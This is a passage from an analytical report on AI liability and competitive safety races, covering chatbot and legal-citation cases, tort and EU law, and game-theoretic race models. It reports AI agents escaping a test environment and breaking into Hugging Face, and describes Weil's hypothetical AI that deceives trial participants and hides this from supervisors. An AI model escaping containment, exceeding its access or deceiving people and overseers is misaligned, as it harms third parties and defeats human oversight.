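Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more hopeful. Races to the bottom on safety are common in history, and the essay lists American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. Companies raced because they could push the cost of poor safety onto workers, passengers and customers, who found it hard to judge the danger. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

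Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety record. General Motors' Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse record. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety. Waymo now leads the market, Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness helped cause Cruise's and Uber's failures.

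The best-known victims were pedestrians, not customers. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Both injuries were spillovers, yet both companies suffered for them. This is good evidence for the skeptics, though it comes from a handful of companies that differed in many ways besides safety. Tesla had also been aggressive, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny but hadn't clearly suffered for its approach. The pressure also came from regulators as well as customers. Cruise fell behind largely because California's regulators took away its permission to drive.

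Social media turned out differently. The algorithms that choose what appears in a user's feed are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more. Critics blame these feeds for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they do. When a car hits someone, the victim, the time and the manufacturer are all known, but a teenager who becomes depressed after years on several platforms can't easily show which of them contributed, or whether any did. Market pressure was arguably too weak to make the companies careful, and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor add that transport has had a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's job.

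They extend the argument to states. A country that lets companies deploy unsafe AI will have most of the accidents at home, so it has no obvious reason to compete with other countries by loosening safety rules. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race, because accidents hurt the country that had them and turned its public against the technology. They leave out military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. Even civilian accidents don't always stay within one country's borders. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe in 1986.

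### A misled passenger

The case of Air Canada's chatbot is close to the skeptics' ideal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

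In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02. This covered C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

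So the delegator bore the loss, but Moffatt had unusual advantages. He had a screenshot of the answer, had dealt with the company directly, knew whom to blame, and was patient enough to pursue a few hundred dollars for fifteen months. The airline pays nothing to customers who give up, so if one misled customer in ten takes the matter this far and recovers only the difference in fares, the airline bears about a tenth of the loss. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. It didn't hold that a careful company must pay for every mistake its chatbot makes.

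### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers ought to be even easier to hold responsible, because they sign what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can punish a lawyer who makes legal claims without reasonable inquiry. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) begins with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that was supposed to teach the profession a lesson. Lawyers used ChatGPT to write their court papers and cited nine decisions that didn't exist. The court fined them $5,000 and published an opinion that lawyers discussed widely.

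Garner, who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, gives the skeptics' view of such penalties. Courts increasingly punish the lawyer who signed rather than the client, and no insurance policy can cover the damage to a lawyer's reputation. Garner thinks a lawyer who has been penalized once is unlikely to skip checking again. That may be true of individual lawyers, but lawyers as a group have kept citing invented cases in court filings.

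The usual source for the numbers is a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. In October 2026, Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, put its total at 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had given 712, although the database has since added older cases, which exaggerates the growth. Many entries concern people who represent themselves, and by Charlotin's own definition an entry needs only a decision that discusses the AI use and finds or implies invented material. Some end in a mere warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involve a lawyer:

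| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

That is about 17 a month in 2025 and 39 a month in 2026. Sanctions have not brought the number down. It is harder to tell whether they have reduced the share of filings with invented cases, because more lawyers use AI every year, judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes, and nobody counts the ones that go unnoticed. Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter, and quotes a federal court in Indiana that said the same in 2025 about earlier penalties. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of software for detecting invented citations, reports that courts have raised their penalties because lighter ones didn't work, and calls sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied".

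Fines alone may be too small to make checking citations worthwhile for a lawyer. Rodriguez found that individual lawyers were fined between $250 and $7,500, and the median sum in Vaquill's count, which includes awards of legal fees, was $3,000. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes an hour that a lawyer could bill at $300, and that the only risk of not checking is a $3,000 fine. Skipping the check then saves money on average unless there is more than a one in ten chance that the brief contains a fake that somebody catches. The risk of suspension raises the expected penalty, but only 116 of Vaquill's 587 entries record a professional sanction.

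Cheaper checking would change it too. Demir tested AI models on questions where the correct court ruling was missing from the options. General-purpose models chose a wrong ruling in 38 to 86 per cent of these cases instead of answering that none applied. But Demir halved the best model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second, very cheap model agreed. If such checks become routine, even modest fines might be enough.

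When a lawyer's AI invents cases, opponents bear part of the cost because they have to look up the citations. The *ABA Journal* reports that a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that one lawyer had failed to check the other side's citations. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who withdraws a faulty filing within 21 days of an opponent's notice avoids sanctions on that opponent's motion, so the opponent can't use the motion to recover what it spent finding the fakes. Rodriguez wants to remove this protection for invented cases and let judges order compensation more freely.

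People who are awarded compensation may not receive it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the invented citations, after they had tried to collect from him directly and got "the runaround". The same judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, so the client lost too. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and for other misconduct. Another fine may have little effect on this lawyer, who Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports owes more than $647,000 in judgments, most of it unrelated to that sanction.

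### The break-in at Hugging Face

When a delegated AI fails, it can hurt a company with no connection to the delegator's business. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's figure of about 700 agents and an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face had to detect and stop the attack on its own. The agents also accessed five datasets belonging to its customers.

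California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, it seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, repayment of money improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted one per agent for each entity, the penalties would total $3.5 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. Giving up profits could cost much more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other states may follow. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

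Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face may have to sue separately to recover its losses from the attack. OpenAI's incentives depend on how much it expects to pay, not on who receives the money. No court had ruled on California's suit by early December 2026.

### The law in December 2026

Most Americans with a claim over AI rely on tort law, the largely judge-made state rules under which injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This includes companies that build or use AI systems. Under this standard, called negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if its AI does harm. Under strict liability, it has to pay even if it was careful, but courts mostly reserve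 that rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and for some defective products.

Foreseeability also matters because courts typically reject claims for injuries the defendant couldn't have foreseen. That is one reason California insists that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, the few courts that had considered the question mostly didn't treat software on its own as a product. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI go forward. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, the kind of argument Air Canada tried. SiliconANGLE's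 *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes Florida's June complaint, the first by a US state, which alleges that ChatGPT endangers its users and that OpenAI ignored safety warnings.

Better law doesn't help a victim who can't prove what happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Harm spread thinly across many people or several states is also hard to take to court, and tort law offers little remedy for election interference or a polluted information environment.

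The European Union has moved further toward strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products sold from then on. If a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, the manufacturer must pay, even if nobody was negligent. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm. The directive also drops the €70 million liability cap that the old rules let countries set.

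But the directive is aimed at manufacturers, so it would apply to the company that sold Ash its claims software, but not normally to Ash itself. Only individuals can claim under it, so Birch couldn't. A companion proposal would have made it easier to sue negligent users of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, which leaves those claims to national law.

Some insurers have become wary of covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. But the start-up Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sells cover for losses from AI that performs badly. An exclusion leaves the delegator to pay for the whole loss, which should make a rich company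 more careful, but if the delegator is too poor to pay, the victim bears the loss.

### Damage larger than the company

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why liability weakens when the harm could exceed what the person responsible owns. People can't pay more than they have, so they lose the same amount however far the harm exceeds it.

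Suppose Ash is worth 50 million and gains 7 million a year by delegating, before any damages. Each year its AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 million in damage, perhaps by leaking medical records. The expected damage is 10 million a year, more than the gain, so Ash shouldn't delegate. But Ash can't pay more than 50 million, so its own expected loss is only 0.5 million, and it goes ahead. Ash would also refuse a safeguard that costs 1 million a year and halves the risk, because the safeguard would save Ash only 0.25 million, even though it would prevent 5 million of expected damage.

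Askell and colleagues make the same observation about AI companies, and van der Merwe and colleagues treat it as a main reason to prefer regulation to lawsuits. Shavell added that such a company has little reason to buy full insurance. Ash, for example, would have to pay at least 10 million a year for a policy that protects it from an expected loss of 0.5 million.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for catastrophes that nearly happened, because nobody would be able to pay for a real one. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on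 average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each, on top of compensation for their injuries.

The proposal would require changes in the law. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. The proposed damages would also be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times will be constitutional. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't occur. Weil answers that regulators face the same problem earlier, before any failure has shown them how the system goes wrong.

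An award of $2 billion gives the right incentive only if such systems almost always produce a near miss that reaches court. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Few companies could pay that, so the original problem returns. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works badly if catastrophes tend to come without smaller warnings. The disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues depends largely on whether they do, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

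Weil's other proposal is compulsory insurance that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities. It works well in the example above. Without the safeguard, Ash's premium would be at least 10 million, so it would lose money by delegating. With the safeguard, the premium could fall to about 5 million. Ash would then spend 6 million in total to gain 7 million, so it would buy the safeguard and delegate. This requires an insurer that is willing to cover a loss of 1,000 million and can tell whether the safeguard works. The new exclusions suggest that many insurers aren't yet confident that they can price AI risks.

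### What full liability changes

Suppose all these problems were solved, so that courts always held the company responsible, however careful it was, and always awarded and collected full damages. How much of the dilemma between Ash and Birch would disappear?

The answer depends on what makes up the spillover, x = e + r. The first part, e, is the cost to Birch of Ash's failures, for instance when Ash's software wrongly passes accident bills on to Birch. The second, r, is the business Birch loses because Ash has become cheaper or faster. As before, g is Ash's own gain, here its gross benefit minus its own failure costs.

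Full liability makes Ash pay e to Birch. Ash's gain from delegating falls from g to g − e, and the cost to Birch falls from e + r to r. Liability therefore affects whether each gains by delegating. But if both delegate, each pays e and receives e, so each ends at g − e − r, as it would without liability.

| Market | Who bears e | Own gain | Cost to rival | What both do | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
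| Benefit 10, own failure cost 3, e = 2, r = 8 | The rival | 7 | 10 | Delegate | −3 |
| The same | The delegator | 5 | 8 | Delegate | −3 |
| Benefit 4, own failure cost 1, e = 5, r = 0 | The rival | 3 | 5 | Delegate | −2 |
| The same | The delegator | −2 | 0 | Restrain | 0 |

With r = 8, the software works fairly well, and most of the harm to the rival comes from competition. Liability reduces the gain from delegating, but the gain is still 5, so both insurers delegate and each loses 3. With r = 0, all the harm comes from failures. Liability turns a gain of 3 into a loss of 2, so both insurers stop delegating and the dilemma disappears.

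In general, full liability ends a prisoner's dilemma if g is smaller than e, but the dilemma remains if g lies between e and e + r. A dilemma can exist even when e is zero and each insurer bears all of its own risk, because r alone may exceed g.

Ash and Birch can stop cutting safety and still race to delegate, which limits what follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's history. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that companies stop racing to cut safety once they bear the cost of failures, since Ash now has a reason to buy every safeguard that costs less than the failures it prevents.

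Courts could remove r only by making Ash pay for the customers it wins, and they don't do that because taking a rival's customers with lower premiums isn't a legal wrong. Weil concedes a related limit. If Meta publishes an AI model, Chinese labs learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and its rushed system then hurts someone, no court will plausibly hold Meta liable, although Meta's choice added to the pressure on OpenAI.

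Actual liability also covers only part of the damage. In the market with r = 0, Ash gains 3 from delegating and its failures cost Birch 5, so Ash stops delegating only if it expects to pay more than 60 per cent of the damage. If it pays a tenth, as in the airline example, it keeps delegating. A negligence rule also leaves some damage uncompensated, because Birch bears the damage from any failures that occur despite Ash's reasonable care.

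Liability can do good without stopping delegation. Suppose a safeguard that costs 1 would prevent all the failures that hurt Birch in that market. Ash has no reason to buy it unless Ash is liable for the harm, in which case it buys the safeguard and keeps 3 − 1 = 2. If Birch does the same, each ends up with +2, which is better than restraint. The skeptics' argument is strongest in cases like this, where failures cause the harm, someone can trace them, and preventing them costs little.

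Liability can also discourage worthwhile delegation if delegating benefits the rival as well as harming it. Let g = 3 and e = 5, and suppose that Ash's fraud detection also drives away criminals who would have cost Birch 4, and that Birch's does the same for Ash. Each insurer's delegation then costs the other only 1 overall, so without liability both delegate and each ends at +2. If courts charge each insurer for the 5 but give it no credit for the 4, delegating costs it 2, so both restrain and each gets 0. Liability has then created a dilemma in which the insurers delegate too little. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately while still making companies pay for the harm.

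Payments to people outside the market work differently because they don't come back to the insurers. In the market with r = 8, suppose each insurer's software also refuses its policyholders valid claims worth 6. If the law makes the insurer pay those claims in full, its gain from delegating falls from 5 to −1. Both insurers then choose restraint and each gets 0 instead of −3, so a law meant to protect policyholders would also end the insurers' dilemma.

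## Can a dilemma remain when each bears its own risk?

A firm that pays for all its own failures can still hurt a rival by winning its customers. The harm is greatest in a race for a single prize, because the loser gets nothing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race between AI developers. In the main version, only developers who skip safety precautions can suffer a setback, so each bears the risk it creates. A dilemma still arises when that risk is moderate.

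### A race in which only the careless crash

Two teams compete for supremacy in a field of AI. Reaching it takes a fixed number of development rounds at speed 1. A team that works safely pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a team that works unsafely saves that cost and moves at a speed s > 1. Both sell products along the way and split this income in proportion to their speeds. The team that finishes first also wins a final prize, which the teams share if they finish together. A team that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and a team that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk. A team caught working unsafely also loses its income for that round.

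The model covers how companies develop AI, not whether they let it act for them. Its logic applies to delegation if handing work to AI makes a firm faster, exposes it to setbacks of its own and lets it take business from slower rivals. Ash would meet these conditions if its software settled claims with nobody checking them. But insurers compete for customers year after year, so the model's single huge prize fits them less well than it fits two firms competing for the same government contract.

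Suppose the prize is so large that the cost of precautions and the income along the way hardly matter. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a team that wins the prize in two thirds of the time gets 1.5 times as much. Let 1 be the value of the whole prize to a team that wins it at safe speed. The payoffs are then:

- Two safe teams finish together and get 1/2 each.
- An unsafe team beats a safe one, takes the whole prize sooner and keeps it with probability 1 − p, so it expects s(1 − p). The safe team gets 0.
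- Two unsafe teams share the prize sooner and expect s(1 − p)/2 each.

Both teams do better under mutual safety than under mutual risk-taking if 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or equivalently, if p > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which behaviour would spread, Han and colleagues imagined a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Safety has the advantage if safe teams earn more than unsafe ones when the population is evenly split. A safe team then gets 1/2 from half its races and 0 from the rest. An unsafe team gets s(1 − p) from half its races and s(1 − p)/2 from the rest. So safety has the advantage if 1/2 is more than 3s(1 − p)/2, which means p must exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

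If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the region above 0.78 the compliance zone, where safety is better for both teams and spreads. The region below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where unsafe work is better for both and spreads. In the dilemma zone, between the two boundaries, both teams would be better off safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway.

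A team that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move doesn't shift these boundaries, because it is already behind by the time it reacts. More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams, the lower boundary stays at 0.33, but the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. Han and colleagues also let an unsafe team's setback destroy its safe rival's earnings. Neither boundary moved, because a safe team that has lost the race has almost no earnings to destroy.

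### When enforcing safety does harm

In the innovation zone, a rule that forces every team to be safe lowers the teams' payoffs. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.1, two unsafe teams get 0.675 each and two safe teams get 0.5 each, so the rule would cut each team's payoff by about a quarter. With p = 0.5, two unsafe teams get only 0.375 each, and the same rule would raise their payoffs by a third. In the compliance zone, the rule would change little because most teams are already safe. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating before anyone knows which zone a race is in, and they admit that the data to determine this don't yet exist.

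Their warning depends on measuring welfare as the racers' average payoff. The model leaves out customers and bystanders, such as Ash's policyholders. Even in the version with shared setbacks, the damage spreads only to other racers.

The innovation zone also exists only because the prize is worth more when it comes early. If timing didn't matter, two unsafe teams would each get (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2 at any risk, so mutual safety would always be better. The warning is therefore most convincing when speed creates value, such as by getting a new drug to patients a year sooner. It is much weaker when speed only determines which of two firms wins a contract.

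### The games inside the zones

Han and colleagues don't match their zones to the textbook games, so the following derivation from their payoffs is this report's own. Let q = s(1 − p), a lone unsafe team's expected payoff. Two safe teams get 1/2 each, a lone safe team gets 0, and two unsafe teams get q/2 each.

Against an unsafe rival, unsafe work always pays better, and against a safe one it does so only if q is above 1/2. Mutual risk-taking beats mutual safety only if q is above 1. The race is therefore a stag hunt when q is below 1/2, a prisoner's dilemma when q is between 1/2 and 1, and a deadlock when q is above 1. With s = 1.5, the zones contain these games:

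| Setback probability p | q | Each gets if both are safe | Lone unsafe team gets | Each gets if both are unsafe | Game | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.675 | Deadlock | Innovation |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Stag hunt | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Stag hunt | Compliance |

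The dilemma zone therefore contains two different games, one below p = 0.67 and one above it. A temporary safety rule could have a lasting effect only in the game above 0.67.

Even the compliance zone isn't a harmony game. When the setback probability p is 0.9, a team whose rival is unsafe gets 0 by working safely and 0.075 by working unsafely. If each team expects the other to be unsafe, both will work unsafely, and each will get 15 per cent of what mutual safety would have given it. Teams can get stuck this way at any setback probability below 1.

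### What the careful loser keeps

The trap exists because a safe team that loses the race gets nothing. In the model, it gets nothing even when its unsafe rival has a setback, because the prize disappears along with the rival's earnings. That may be realistic if one company's accident leads to a ban on the whole technology. But in the race to build robotaxis, the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber.

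Suppose a team takes the prize if it survives and its rival doesn't. A safe team then gets p against an unsafe rival, and two unsafe teams get q(1 + p)/2 each, because one sometimes outlasts the other. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.8, a team facing an unsafe rival gets 0.8 if it is safe and 0.27 if it is unsafe. Against a safe rival, it gets 0.5 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. Safety is now the best choice in both cases, and no other outcome is better for both teams, so there is no longer a dilemma. With p = 0.5, which gave a prisoner's dilemma before, the race becomes a deadlock, because two unsafe teams now get 0.56 each, more than the 0.5 they would get if both were safe.

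A careful team also keeps something if the race is long and income along the way matters more than the final prize. This is closer to the position of two insurers. Han and colleagues' standard example has an income of 4 per round for the teams to share and precautions that cost 1. Before any setbacks, two safe teams get 1 each per round, two unsafe teams get 2 each, and if only one is unsafe it gets 2.4 and the safe team 0.6. Multiplying the unsafe teams' payoffs by 1 − p gives a different game in each range of risk:

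| Setback probability p | Game in a long race |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 0.58 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.58 to 0.7 | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.7 | Harmony game, everyone is safe |

The prisoner's dilemma shrinks to a narrow band and a true harmony game appears, because 0.6 is better than a small chance of 2.

Long races can also make teams too careful. Suppose monitoring catches unsafe work half the time and p is only 0.1. Two unsafe teams then get 1.35 each per round, while two safe teams get 1 each. Safety still spreads, because a safe team takes the whole market whenever monitoring catches its rival. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases less monitoring would make the racers better off. For Ash and Birch, this would mean that frequent audits were keeping them from using software that would benefit them both.

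### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind for money. Pairs of participants played online as two competing companies. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were the same as in the long race above, from 0.6 to 2.4 units. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. At the end, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

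Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

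Fernández Domingos and Han worked out what players could expect to earn if each made the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Lone unsafe player | Lone safe player | Both always unsafe | Game | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Stag hunt | 56% |

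By their calculation, mutual safety gives a higher payoff than mutual risk-taking when the maximum risk is above 13 per cent. From 52 to 92 per cent, both outcomes are stable, and above 92 per cent only mutual safety is. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma between 13 and 52 per cent, and none of the three groups played in that range.

Players could also react to each other, which made the game harder than it looks in the table. A player who chose unsafe development once and safe development from then on would finish half a step ahead of one who was always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player would win the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent. So always being safe isn't a stable choice once such strategies are available. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that only starting safe and then copying the other player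 was stable at the 90 per cent maximum.

In the 90 per cent group, two players who were always safe would have earned, on average, about nine times as much as two who were always unsafe. Participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time, although nobody's risk-taking could cause a setback for anyone else. This is some evidence that bearing one's own risk isn't enough to make people careful in a race. But the experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

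Both of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose safe development no more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they raced. The 10 per cent group chose unsafe development more often, but the researchers added that group later, and South Africans made up more than two thirds of it, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group. The difference may therefore come partly from who took part.

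The effect in the title comes from a search through the data afterwards. If both players had just chosen safe development, the odds that a player would switch to unsafe development were about a third higher for each step that the player was behind. This was barely significant in an analysis that accounted for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that didn't (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, being further behind was weakly associated with lower odds of choosing it again. A more robust finding is that participants had roughly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if the other player had just done so, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

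### A catastrophe that hits everyone

Unlike a private setback, a catastrophe also harms careful firms. Barnett saw this as a reason for well-informed developers to hold back. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

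According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In an example with invented numbers, two labs can try to build AGI. Building it safely is worth 10 to whichever lab does so first, and a catastrophe is a loss of 20 for each lab, whoever causes it. A lab that works alone takes its time and has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, they hurry, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 40 per cent, and each lab is equally likely to win.

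| | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab builds AGI | | 0 |
| Only this lab does | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | +1 |
| Only the other lab does | −0.3 × 20 | −6 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 10 ÷ 2 − 0.4 × 20 | −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a lab +1 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −5 instead of −6 if the other races. Both therefore race and expect to lose 5, even though neither is mistaken about the danger.

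When the other lab is racing, only the danger a lab would add by joining can deter it. Here joining adds 10 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 2 for the lab, while its chance of the prize is worth 3. If each lab lost 40 in a catastrophe instead of 20, the expected loss from joining would be 4, and both labs would hold back whatever the other did, as Barnett expects. But if the rival would be just as dangerous alone, joining would add no risk, and even a loss of 1,000 wouldn't deter a lab from joining once its rival was racing.

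*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region". It assumes that whoever comes second has no chance of controlling the technology. Firms then deploy as early as they can, even when they expect a loss from doing so, and the larger the potential catastrophe, the wider the range of conditions in which this happens. Well-designed liability can still deter them.

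Regulation can backfire in the Chicago model too. Limits on computing power always delay AGI, but whether they make it safer depends on the number of firms. In a race with few firms, firms can spend extra resources on safety as well as speed, so taking resources away may raise the risk of doom. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for common rules, as Schelling's hockey players do.

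### How much of the race would remain?

Making each lab count all the danger it creates would slow the race without ending it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much racing would remain among three labs. Normally each lab considers only a third of the danger its research adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by being early. Gan removed these two motives one at a time:

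| What the labs respond to | Share of computing power used to advance AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the danger they add | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all the danger they add | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the danger, with no reward for being first | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule that is best for all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

If the labs counted all the danger they add, they would move about three fifths of the way from the race to the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same change closes about four fifths of the gap. These results illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. If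 being first matters less than Gan assumed, liability would close more of the gap.

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. The effect seems modest in Gan's figures. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring.

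Rivals who can watch each other and change speed at any time may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm goes above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the danger above the threshold is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, as in a stag hunt. If it is high, only restraint is stable. No government has to step in, because a leader that pauses protects its own future profits.

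The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have more reason to wait than the racers in the other models. They earn profits continuously and there is no final prize, so a firm that falls behind still has an income to protect. Each firm can also immediately see when the other speeds up. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

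## Are competing firms worse off when all of them automate?

In the races described so far, firms compete for a prize or a market whose size doesn't depend on how they compete. But a firm that replaces its staff with AI may shrink the market, because employees are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect and concludes that competing firms lay off so many people that workers and owners are both worse off than if the firms had jointly chosen a lower level of automation. With other parameter values, though, full automation is the best outcome for the owners as a group in the same model.

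### Employees as customers

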